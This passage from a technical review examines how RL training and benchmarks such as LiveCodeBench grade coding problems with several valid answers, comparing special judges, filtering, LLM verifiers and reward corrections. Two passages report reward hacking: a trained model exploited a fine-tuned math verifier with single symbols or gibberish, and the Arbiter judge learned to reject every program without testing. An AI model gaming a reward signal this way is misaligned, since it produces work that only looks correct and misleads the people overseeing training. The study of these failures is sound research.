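Judging four problems fairly raises a model's score by between one and three points. Stronger models gain more because they solve more of the four, so output matching rejects more of their correct programs. The four problems account for nearly a quarter of Fable 5's apparent failures (3.0 of 12.6 points) and about 1% of Qwen3.6-35B's.

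Gao and colleagues re-examined only programs that LiveCodeBench had rejected, so their corrections could only raise scores. The corrections don't show how many wrong programs LiveCodeBench accepts.

LiveCodeBench seems to contain fewer multi-answer problems than the usual training collections. Four of these hundred problems are multi-answer, compared with the earlier estimate of a tenth to a third for the training collections. LiveCodeBench's own list of known errors includes eleven more, all outside these hundred. That makes fifteen known cases among about 1,055 problems, or at least 1.4% of the benchmark.

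ScaleBox lists LiveCodeBench among its supported benchmarks under ordinary input and output, separate from the benchmark that uses special judges. Zheng and colleagues therefore probably graded their trained models by output matching, which affects how to interpret their results.

The comparison is more trustworthy in one respect because the final test did not use the generated judges. A model that had only learned to satisfy a faulty judge would have gained nothing. The improvement must also have come mostly from test problems with a single correct answer, although the judges changed the rewards only on problems with more than one. More accurate verdicts on those training problems therefore seem to have improved the model's programming in general.

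The test could also underestimate the benefit. A model trained with judges gets no credit if it solves a multi-answer problem but prints a valid answer other than the stored one, while a model trained with matching may score better because it has learned to choose answers the way reference solutions do. The effect could be noticeable next to the gains on the full set, since the four problems that Gao and colleagues judged again would be worth up to 2.4 points in v6 if all of them were included. But all four are hard, and even Qwen3.6-35B gained only one point from them, so a weaker model such as Qwen3-8B without thinking probably lost less.

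The input fault could distort comparisons between training runs by more than this. LiveCodeBench runs each Python program inside the grader's own process and replaces standard input with an imitation. In that imitation, `sys.stdin.buffer.readline()` returned the first line every time, so correct programs that used it to read several lines failed.

In the main part of the study by Gao and colleagues, 371 of 5,425 programs read their input this way. LiveCodeBench rejected 86% of them, compared with 18% of the others. Fable 5 never used this method. The repair raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score by 8.4 points in a single call and by 12.6 points with several copies working together.

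Reinforcement learning can change such habits. If the training sandbox handles this method correctly, nothing discourages a model from adopting it, and the model's LiveCodeBench score can then fall even though its programs are no worse. This alone could make two training runs differ by several points. Whether it affected any published comparison depends on the grader each team used. Zheng and colleagues have their own sandbox for LiveCodeBench, so their results are probably unaffected.

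The strongest models score close to the maximum on this benchmark. Vals AI's results page, *LiveCodeBench* (2026), listed Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.52% on September 1, 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. The benchmark can still distinguish the small models in these training experiments, but for a leading model, a gain of one or two points would be hard to separate from grading errors.

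### Training stability

Zheng and colleagues also conclude that judges make training more stable. The word can refer to different properties of a run, which need different evidence:

| Meaning of "stable" | Evidence needed | What the ScaleBox experiment offers |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't collapse | Scores that don't fall sharply later in training | Every trained model scores above the untrained one |
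| The curve is steady | Small ups and downs between neighboring checkpoints | Curves for the small set, without a measure of their fluctuation |
| Repeated runs agree | Several runs that differ only in their random choices | No repeated runs |

No run seems to have collapsed, whether it used matching or special judges. In the noise experiments described earlier, collapse came mainly from graders that accept wrong programs. Matching on these problems mostly rejects correct programs instead, so there was little reason to expect a collapse.

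The team bases its claim about stability mainly on the v5 scores during training on the small set, where the model trained with judges stayed ahead throughout. But a model can stay ahead without its scores being any steadier. Suppose one model scores 27, 30, 28 and 31 at four checkpoints, and another scores 32, 35, 33 and 36. The second is always five points ahead, but both go up and down by the same amounts.

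The team also plots the reward during training, which is higher with judges. It would be higher even if the judges had no effect on learning, because a ScaleBox judge runs only on outputs that matching has rejected. For a given set of programs, it can therefore raise the reward but not lower it. In the earlier group of eight programs, the average reward is 0.25 with matching and 0.75 with a perfect judge, although the model is the same.

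Zheng and colleagues suggest that cleaner rewards reduce the variance in how training assigns credit to programs. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow directly from the errors that matching makes. Those errors repeat, so they push the model in a consistent direction instead of adding random noise. They can still make updates more erratic, because rare matches get very large advantages and occur on different problems from step to step. Testing the explanation would require training several times with each grader and comparing how much the scores vary across runs.

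### Better tests and judges together

Datasets that add special judges usually change the tests too. CodeContests+ and HardTests both replaced the old test inputs and added judges, and Klear-CodeTest has new tests and a procedure for writing judges. Measuring the effect of each change separately would require training four models, one for each combination of old or new tests with output matching or special judges. None of the three teams did this, and each instead compared its complete dataset with an older one.

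Wang and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both tested their models on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to February 2025 and reported the scores by difficulty:

| Model and training data | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 32B model, CodeContests | 95.8% | 78.6% | 32.9% | |
| The same, CodeContests+ | 96.5% | 81.2% | 34.0% | |
| Fu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, untrained | 95.7% | 66.9% | 21.5% | 54.1% |
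| The same, older tests | 98.5% | 69.7% | 26.0% | 57.3% |
| The same, Klear-CodeTest | 98.6% | 72.3% | 27.5% | 59.1% |

In both experiments, the newer data raised the score on medium problems by 2.6 points and on easy and hard problems by less. Easy problems leave little room for improvement. The models still fail most of the hard problems, perhaps because better verdicts help only when the model sometimes writes a correct program. The 32B model's overall gain must be between 0.7 and 2.6 points, since it is an average of the gains at the three levels.

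Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on examples of reasoning, then trained it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops groups in which all rewards are equal. They averaged each score over 15 programs per problem, which leaves less sampling error than the four programs in the ScaleBox test. But they report only one result for each dataset, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

The paper is inconsistent about which problems the two runs used. In the data-cleaning section, the team says both runs used the same problems. Later they say they trained on the original CodeContests and on the high-quality subset of CodeContests+ described earlier. If the later description is right, the runs differed in their problems as well as in their tests and judges, and some of the gain could come from leaving out bad problems.

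DAPO may also have made the difference smaller than the faults in CodeContests would suggest. When the old grader rejects nearly every correct program for a problem, all the programs in a group often get the same reward. DAPO replaces those groups with samples from other problems, so many of the worst problems would have wasted computing time without teaching the model anything wrong. With plain GRPO, which keeps those groups in the batch, each step would have contained fewer useful programs.

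Fu and colleagues also used DAPO, with Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, 16 rollouts per problem and answers of up to 32,000 tokens. Each run used 3,000 training problems, with 16 randomly selected tests per problem. After 65 steps, training with the older tests had added 3.2 points to the untrained model's score, and training with the new tests had added 5.0. The difference of 1.8 points equals about five problems if the test set is the same 279 problems that ScaleBox used.

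However, the two runs didn't use the same 3,000 problems. For each run, the team had the untrained model attempt each problem several times, checked the attempts with that run's tests, and dropped the problems it never solved. A problem on which the old tests reject every correct program would drop out of the first run but could stay in the second. The opposite could happen if the old tests were weak enough to accept the model's incorrect programs. The new tests therefore affected both the choice of problems and the rewards, and the experiment doesn't show which effect was larger.

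Fu and colleagues' result provides even less evidence about special judges, because they don't mention whether either training run used them. It is best read as evidence about the whole process of building a dataset.

The team also claims better training stability. They describe curves in which the model trained with the new tests kept improving late in the run, most clearly on medium and hard problems. This is evidence that the model kept progressing and didn't collapse over 65 steps. As with ScaleBox, the team reports no repeated runs, so the curves can't show whether the new tests make the outcome more predictable.

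### The same problems with a different grader

In both of their training runs, He and colleagues used the same set of about 5,000 problems and the same settings, which avoided the difficulty with problem selection. Only the grader changed. One run used the tests from TACO, and the other used the tests and judging functions from HardTests. About a quarter of the problems in HardTests have a judging function, but the share among these 5,000 isn't given.

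In one example from HardTests, a problem from the contest site AtCoder gives two whole numbers, T and X, and asks for T/X with an error of at most 0.001. A model wrote a correct program that prints ten decimal places. It passed the official tests but failed TACO's, because TACO compares answers as text and its stored answers can have a different number of digits. The HardTests judging function calculates T/X itself and accepts any answer within the tolerance. A general rule for decimals would have been enough here, so some of the benefit of judging functions doesn't require a separate program for each problem.

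The model was again Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO and 32 rollouts per problem to write C++ programs. The team tested it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems that use standard input and output. Besides pass@1, they report pass@10, the share of problems for which at least one of ten programs is correct:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| TACO tests | 36.95% | 57.14% |
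| HardTests tests and judging functions | 39.42% | 64.76% |

He and colleagues conclude that training with TACO's tests harmed the model, while training with their own tests, HardTests, improved it. But the model trained with HardTests scores only 0.9 points higher in pass@1 than the untrained model, or about one problem out of 105. The model trained with TACO's tests scores 1.5 points lower than the untrained one, or less than two problems. The two trained models differ by fewer than three problems.

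The small changes in pass@1 may also partly reflect how short the training was. The team chose the checkpoint with the best validation reward from the first 100 steps of each run. If the batch size of 32 counts problems, 100 steps cover at most 3,200 of the 5,000 problems.

The validation curves are also hard to interpret. The reward was generally higher in the run with HardTests, which the team takes as a sign of better rewards. But if each run calculated its validation reward with its own tests, the two curves are on different scales. TACO's tests reject more correct programs, so they would give the same model a lower reward. The LiveCodeBench scores don't have this problem because they use the same tests for both models.

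A second experiment suggests how much these scores vary. The team had Qwen3-4B write five answers to each problem and kept 4,989 problems on which at least one answer passed the HardTests grader and at least one failed. They then fine-tuned three versions of the model on one of its own answers per problem, using answers that had passed for the first, answers that had failed for the second, and answers picked at random for the third. This is supervised fine-tuning, so the grader only selects the examples and gives no rewards.

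| Answers used for fine-tuning | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Failed the tests | 34.00% | 54.92% |
| Picked at random | 32.75% | 57.14% |
| Passed the tests | 36.00% | 60.00% |

All three versions scored lower than the original model in pass@1, and the version trained on passing answers dropped the least. The version trained on a random selection should score between the other two, because its training data mixes passing and failing answers. It does in pass@10, but in pass@1 it scores lowest, 1.25 points below the version trained only on failures. This is probably chance, which suggests that differences of one or two points on these 105 problems don't mean much. The 2.5-point gap between the two graders in reinforcement learning isn't much larger.

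All three selections relied on the HardTests grader, so the results suggest that its verdicts are useful for choosing examples. They don't indicate whether those verdicts are more useful than TACO's or whether the judging functions helped.

The difference in pass@10 after reinforcement learning is larger. With ten attempts per problem, the model trained with TACO's tests solved 60 of the 105 problems, and the model trained with HardTests solved 68. Special judges could plausibly have contributed to this gap, because they don't penalize approaches that lead to other valid answers, and a model that retains more approaches is more likely to solve a problem within ten attempts. But the HardTests run also used harder test inputs, which could have had the same effect by rewarding fewer programs that are wrong or too slow.

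## Remedies other than a special judge

Special judges take work to write and can be wrong, so many teams deal with multi-answer problems in other ways.

### Leaving the problems out

*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) generated tests mainly for problems that need no special judge. In a sample of 1,000 contest problems, about 614 met that condition, and 323 entered the training set after further filters. The condition excluded 39% of the sample, which is higher than any of the earlier estimates of how common multi-answer problems are.

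For *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen and colleagues removed multi-answer problems, interactive problems, and problems that need a website's own code template. After all their filters, 8,520 problems remained. Training on these still raised their 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench v5 from 44.4% to 51.8%, and their 14B model's from 58.6% to 61.1%. A model can therefore improve without training on multi-answer problems, but LiveCodeBench has few of them, so it barely measures the effect of leaving them out.

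The team also put bad problems back into the training data. In one run, they added problems whose tests they couldn't verify or whose official solution failed the tests, and the model stopped improving early. In another, they added problems with weak tests, and accuracy dropped suddenly partway through training. These results support removing problems with unreliable graders, but they don't isolate the effect of multi-answer problems, since an official solution can also fail because a test is invalid.

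Some benchmarks also omit problems that allow several outputs. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), which tests whether models can find inputs that break faulty programs, leaves out 152 problems (23%) because they are interactive or allow several outputs. If the training set and the benchmark both omit these problems, the benchmark won't show that a model is bad at them. A model trained without them gets little practice at choosing an answer that is easy to construct from among many valid ones.

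### Keeping only inputs on which solutions agree

A finer filter removes individual test inputs instead of whole problems. Fu and colleagues keep an input only if two reference solutions give the same output for it. Their final dataset averages 86 tests per problem, compared with 100 generated inputs, and contains 27,965 of the original 28,315 problems, so most problems with multiple valid answers probably remain.

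But two solutions can agree when other answers are also valid. In the earlier problem of finding two positive integers that add up to n, suppose the programs are:

```

Output for n = 5
Reference A:      try 1, 2, 3, ... in turn    1 4
Reference B:      print 1 and n − 1           1 4
Model's program:  split n near the middle     2 3
```

The two reference solutions agree on every input, so the filter removes nothing. Exact match then rejects the model's program whenever n is above 3. Fu and colleagues also require reference solutions to pass the problem's existing tests. If that check used output matching, it favoured solutions whose answers match the stored outputs, which makes the reference solutions more likely to agree with each other.

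A perfect filter would cause a different error by keeping only tests with n = 2, the only input with a single valid output. That output is "1 1", so a program that always prints it would pass every remaining test. The earlier topological sorting tests that contain only chains have the same weakness.

Using more solutions doesn't always make the filter stricter. Kimi Team and colleagues keep a test if at least 7 of 10 submissions agree. Suppose 80% of correct programs print the same answer to some input and the rest each print a different one:

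| Rule | Chance that the input stays |
|---|---|
| Both of two solutions agree | 64% |
| At least 7 of 10 agree | 88% |
| All 30 agree, as in AlphaCode's filter for mutated inputs | 0.1% |

Whenever the 7-of-10 rule keeps the input, exact match rejects 20% of correct programs on it. The rule makes more sense for the Kimi team, which had already excluded most multi-answer problems and needed it to catch bad tests.

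The filter also removes more when one input contains several cases. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), a benchmark that also excludes special-judge problems, 439 of the 500 problems put several cases into one input. If two solutions have an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each case, they agree on all of 20 cases only about 1% of the time, so the filter removes nearly everything unless the two solutions choose their answers in the same way.

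### Asking for one particular answer

A dataset builder can also rewrite the problem statement so that only one answer is correct, for example by asking for the lexicographically smallest one, which has the smallest first number, with ties broken by the second number, and so on. Exact match then works, as with the sorted prime factors earlier, but the rewrite changes the task.

For topological sorting the change is small. A program that could take any available node must now always take the smallest, which requires a data structure that finds it quickly. Other problems change more. Suppose the task is to choose some of the numbers from 1 to 8 so that their sum equals the sum of the rest, and to print the chosen numbers in increasing order:

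```
Any answer:         1 4 5 8      (sum 18)
Smallest answer:    1 2 3 4 8    (sum 18)
```

A simple method takes the outer two numbers of each block of four, which gives "1 4 5 8". It works for any multiple of four but fails the rewritten task. The program now has to add the smallest number that still lets the remaining numbers complete the sum. A model trained on the rewritten version practises this search instead of looking for a convenient pattern.

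The old reference solutions may also fail the new task, so the builder needs new solutions and new reference outputs. Past submissions are no longer useful as labelled examples for the same reason. Another option is to ask only for a number, such as the weight of the heaviest path, but then the model no longer has to print the path. Gupta and Joshi's review of remedies includes no study of rewritten statements, so the effect of rewriting on training is uncertain.

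### Asking a language model when matching fails

Mathematics graders can also reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. They counted an answer as correct only if two language models agreed that it was, and people who reviewed 200 of these judgments found one mistake.

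The team then trained a small model, TinyV, with 1.5 billion parameters, to recheck rejected answers. It reads the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and replies "True" or "False". Because it runs only after the rules reject an answer, it adds just 6% to the training cost. The gain from corrected verdicts mentioned earlier comes from this experiment with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training questions and grader | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
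|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to verify, rules and TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
| Hard to verify, rules only | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
| Easy to verify, rules only | 53.0% | 72.6% | 38.6% | 32.5% | 49.2% |

Nearly all of TinyV's gain is on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions chosen because rules often grade their answers incorrectly. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain is only 0.2 points. For a second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TinyV raised the overall average by 2.8 points.

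The last row of the table is also relevant to leaving problems out. The model trained on easily verified questions did worst on the hard-to-verify ones, worse even than a model trained with a grader that often rejected correct answers. The two sets of questions came from different datasets, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, also used rules first and a language model second. Training with rules alone averaged 55.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, and adding an unmodified 1.5B model as the second judge raised this to 58.3%. Gupta and Joshi, probably using another version of the paper, report a gain of 2.3 points with 25.7% more training time.

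The team then fine-tuned the judge to make it more accurate. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of its acceptances were right. But it did worse when used in training, where after about 450 steps the model being trained had learned to get rewards by answering with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. Training eventually collapsed. The results table still lists 58.1% for this run because it shows each run's best result.

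Judges that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning were harder to fool. One of these, xVerify-3B, accepted at most 1.1% of the wrong answers in each of six groups of tricks, while the fine-tuned judge accepted 11% to 35%. However, Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify improved on a rule-based reward by only 0.8 points in training.

A language model seems a poor choice for checking individual program outputs. To judge a topological order of 100,000 nodes, it would have to compare every arrow with the order, which a few lines of code do exactly. It would also have to judge each new output separately. In a training round with 8,192 programs, there could be about 45,000 outputs to check if 11% of the programs belong to multi-answer problems and each program has 50 tests. Stopping at a program's first failure would reduce that number, but a pipeline that has the model write a special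 judge needs it only once or a few times per problem.

### Arbiter, a trained code judge

A language model can instead judge the program itself. *Beyond the Verdict* describes Arbiter, a 35B model from October 2026 that reads a problem statement and a program, runs its own tests in a sandbox, and predicts whether the official judge would accept the program. When it predicts a rejection, it normally also writes code that generates an input that should make the program fail.

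Reinforcement learning raised its verdict accuracy from 71.41% to 87.41% on 900 programs for the 39 USACO problems mentioned earlier. Two-thirds of these programs are wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would score 66.7%. On the harder problems, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 84.5%.

In a training comparison on those harder problems, Arbiter accepted 76.7% of the correct programs, and 77.8% of the programs it accepted were correct. These figures imply that it accepted about 11% of the wrong programs, which gives a Youden's J of about 0.66. That is lower than for any of the four models that wrote special judges in the ScaleBox test, but the two tests use different problems, and Arbiter's task is harder because it has neither the official tests nor a reference solution.

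Arbiter's training shows that a judge can easily learn a shortcut. The team first rewarded only correct verdicts, and since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the judge could get rewards just by rejecting. It mostly stopped running tests, and its validation accuracy stayed between 56% and 58% while its reward kept rising. In the final version, the judge gets only 0.05 for a correct rejection. It can get up to 0.95 more for evidence, most of it for an input that actually breaks the program.

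To check that evidence, the team needs an input validator, a reference solution and, for multi-answer problems, a special judge. Training Arbiter therefore still requires special judges, though once trained, it can judge problems that have none. It also takes a lot of compute to run. In one comparison, a typical judgment took 7 to 10 turns and 13,000 to 17,000 tokens.

The team used Arbiter to select and improve finished programs, not to reward a model in training. At the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, with a limit of 50 official submissions per problem, GPT-OSS-120B reached an expected 385 points with Arbiter's feedback and 335 with the official judge's. If Arbiter were used as a training reward, a model might exploit it in the same way as the mathematics judges.

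### Correcting the update

Another approach leaves the wrong verdicts in place and adjusts the rewards for known error rates. With a false positive rate FPR, the correction is:

```
corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J
```

Suppose a grader rejects 30% of correct programs and accepts 10% of wrong ones, so J is 0.6. An accepted program then gets a reward of 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.17. On average, correct programs get 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 and wrong programs get 0, as they would from a perfect grader.

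GRPO would cancel this correction, because rescaling the rewards doesn't change the advantages. Gupta and Joshi note that such methods therefore apply the correction after computing the advantages. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that the corrected update is right on average for a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For ordinary GRPO, this holds exactly only if the standard deviation of the true rewards is known, but it has to be estimated.

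The correction also needs both error rates, and it magnifies chance fluctuations when J is small. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a second form that needs only the false negative rate. With a rate of 30%, weights of +0.3 for accepted programs and −0.7 for rejected ones illustrate the idea:

```
Correct program:                      0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0
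Wrong program, FPR 0%:                                − 0.7 = −0.7
Wrong program, FPR 10%:               0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6
```

Wrong programs become less likely in both cases, and the unknown false positive rate affects only the size of the decrease. A small language model estimates the false negative rate by rechecking about 10% of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this form of the correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the grader rejected answers because of their format. With real graders, the corrections scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a rule-based reward.

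Both forms assume that every correct program has the same chance of rejection. Output matching breaks this assumption. In the earlier group of eight programs, exact match accepts two of six correct programs, so J is 1/3 and the first correction triples every advantage:

| Programs | Exact match | Corrected | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, same output as the reference | +1.73 | +5.20 | +0.58 |
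| 4 correct, different valid output | −0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 2 wrong | −0.58 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

The six correct programs now average +0.58, as they would with a perfect judge. But matching errors repeat, so the correction keeps pushing the model away from the same valid outputs, three times as hard as before.

Using a single error rate for the whole dataset also causes trouble when the errors are concentrated on a few problems. Suppose the grader rejects one in seven correct programs overall, but all of the rejections fall on one in seven problems. The correction makes every update about 17% larger, although six in seven problems needed no correction. On the remaining problems, every reward is 0, so rescaling can't recover which programs were correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics experiment with wrong reference answers in which the second form failed even when given the true error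 rates.

### Submitting to a contest site

A contest site has the official tests and judges, so its verdicts are the most reliable, but they can still be wrong. *Beyond the Verdict* uses 1,046 faulty programs, each of which had passed a Chinese contest site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke it.

The greater difficulty with using a contest site is the number of submissions that training needs. With 16 rollouts per problem, three visits to a problem would use 48 of the 50 submissions that the 2026 olympiad allowed. Grading is slow even without such limits. Chen and colleagues needed about nine minutes to test 1,024 programs on their own machines with 64 parallel processes. A contest site is more useful for checking a small sample of programs to estimate how often a training grader is wrong.

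### The options compared

| Remedy | Cost | Errors it removes | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving problems out | Loses a tenth to two-fifths of the problems | Wrong verdicts on the problems removed | Multi-answer problems that the filter misses; a gap in what the model practises |
| Keeping inputs on which solutions agree | Extra runs of reference solutions | Many invalid inputs and some rejections of valid answers | Rejections where the solutions choose alike; thin tests where they don't |
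| Asking for one answer | New statements, solutions and outputs | Rejections of other valid answers | Mistakes in the rewriting; a different and often harder task |
| Language model after matching | A model call for each rejected output | Rejections due to form, at least in mathematics | Wrong acceptances that a model can learn to exploit |
| Arbiter | Thousands of tokens per program, and special judges for its training | Some errors from thin tests and matching | About one wrong verdict in eight on the USACO problems |
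| Correcting the update | Little computing, but needs error rates | The average effect of random errors | Errors tied to particular problems or outputs |
| Contest site | Slow, with limited submissions | Nearly all matching errors and most thin tests | Faults in the official tests |
| Special judge | Model calls and checks for each problem, and slower grading | Most rejections of valid answers | Faulty judges, missed multi-answer problems and thin tests |
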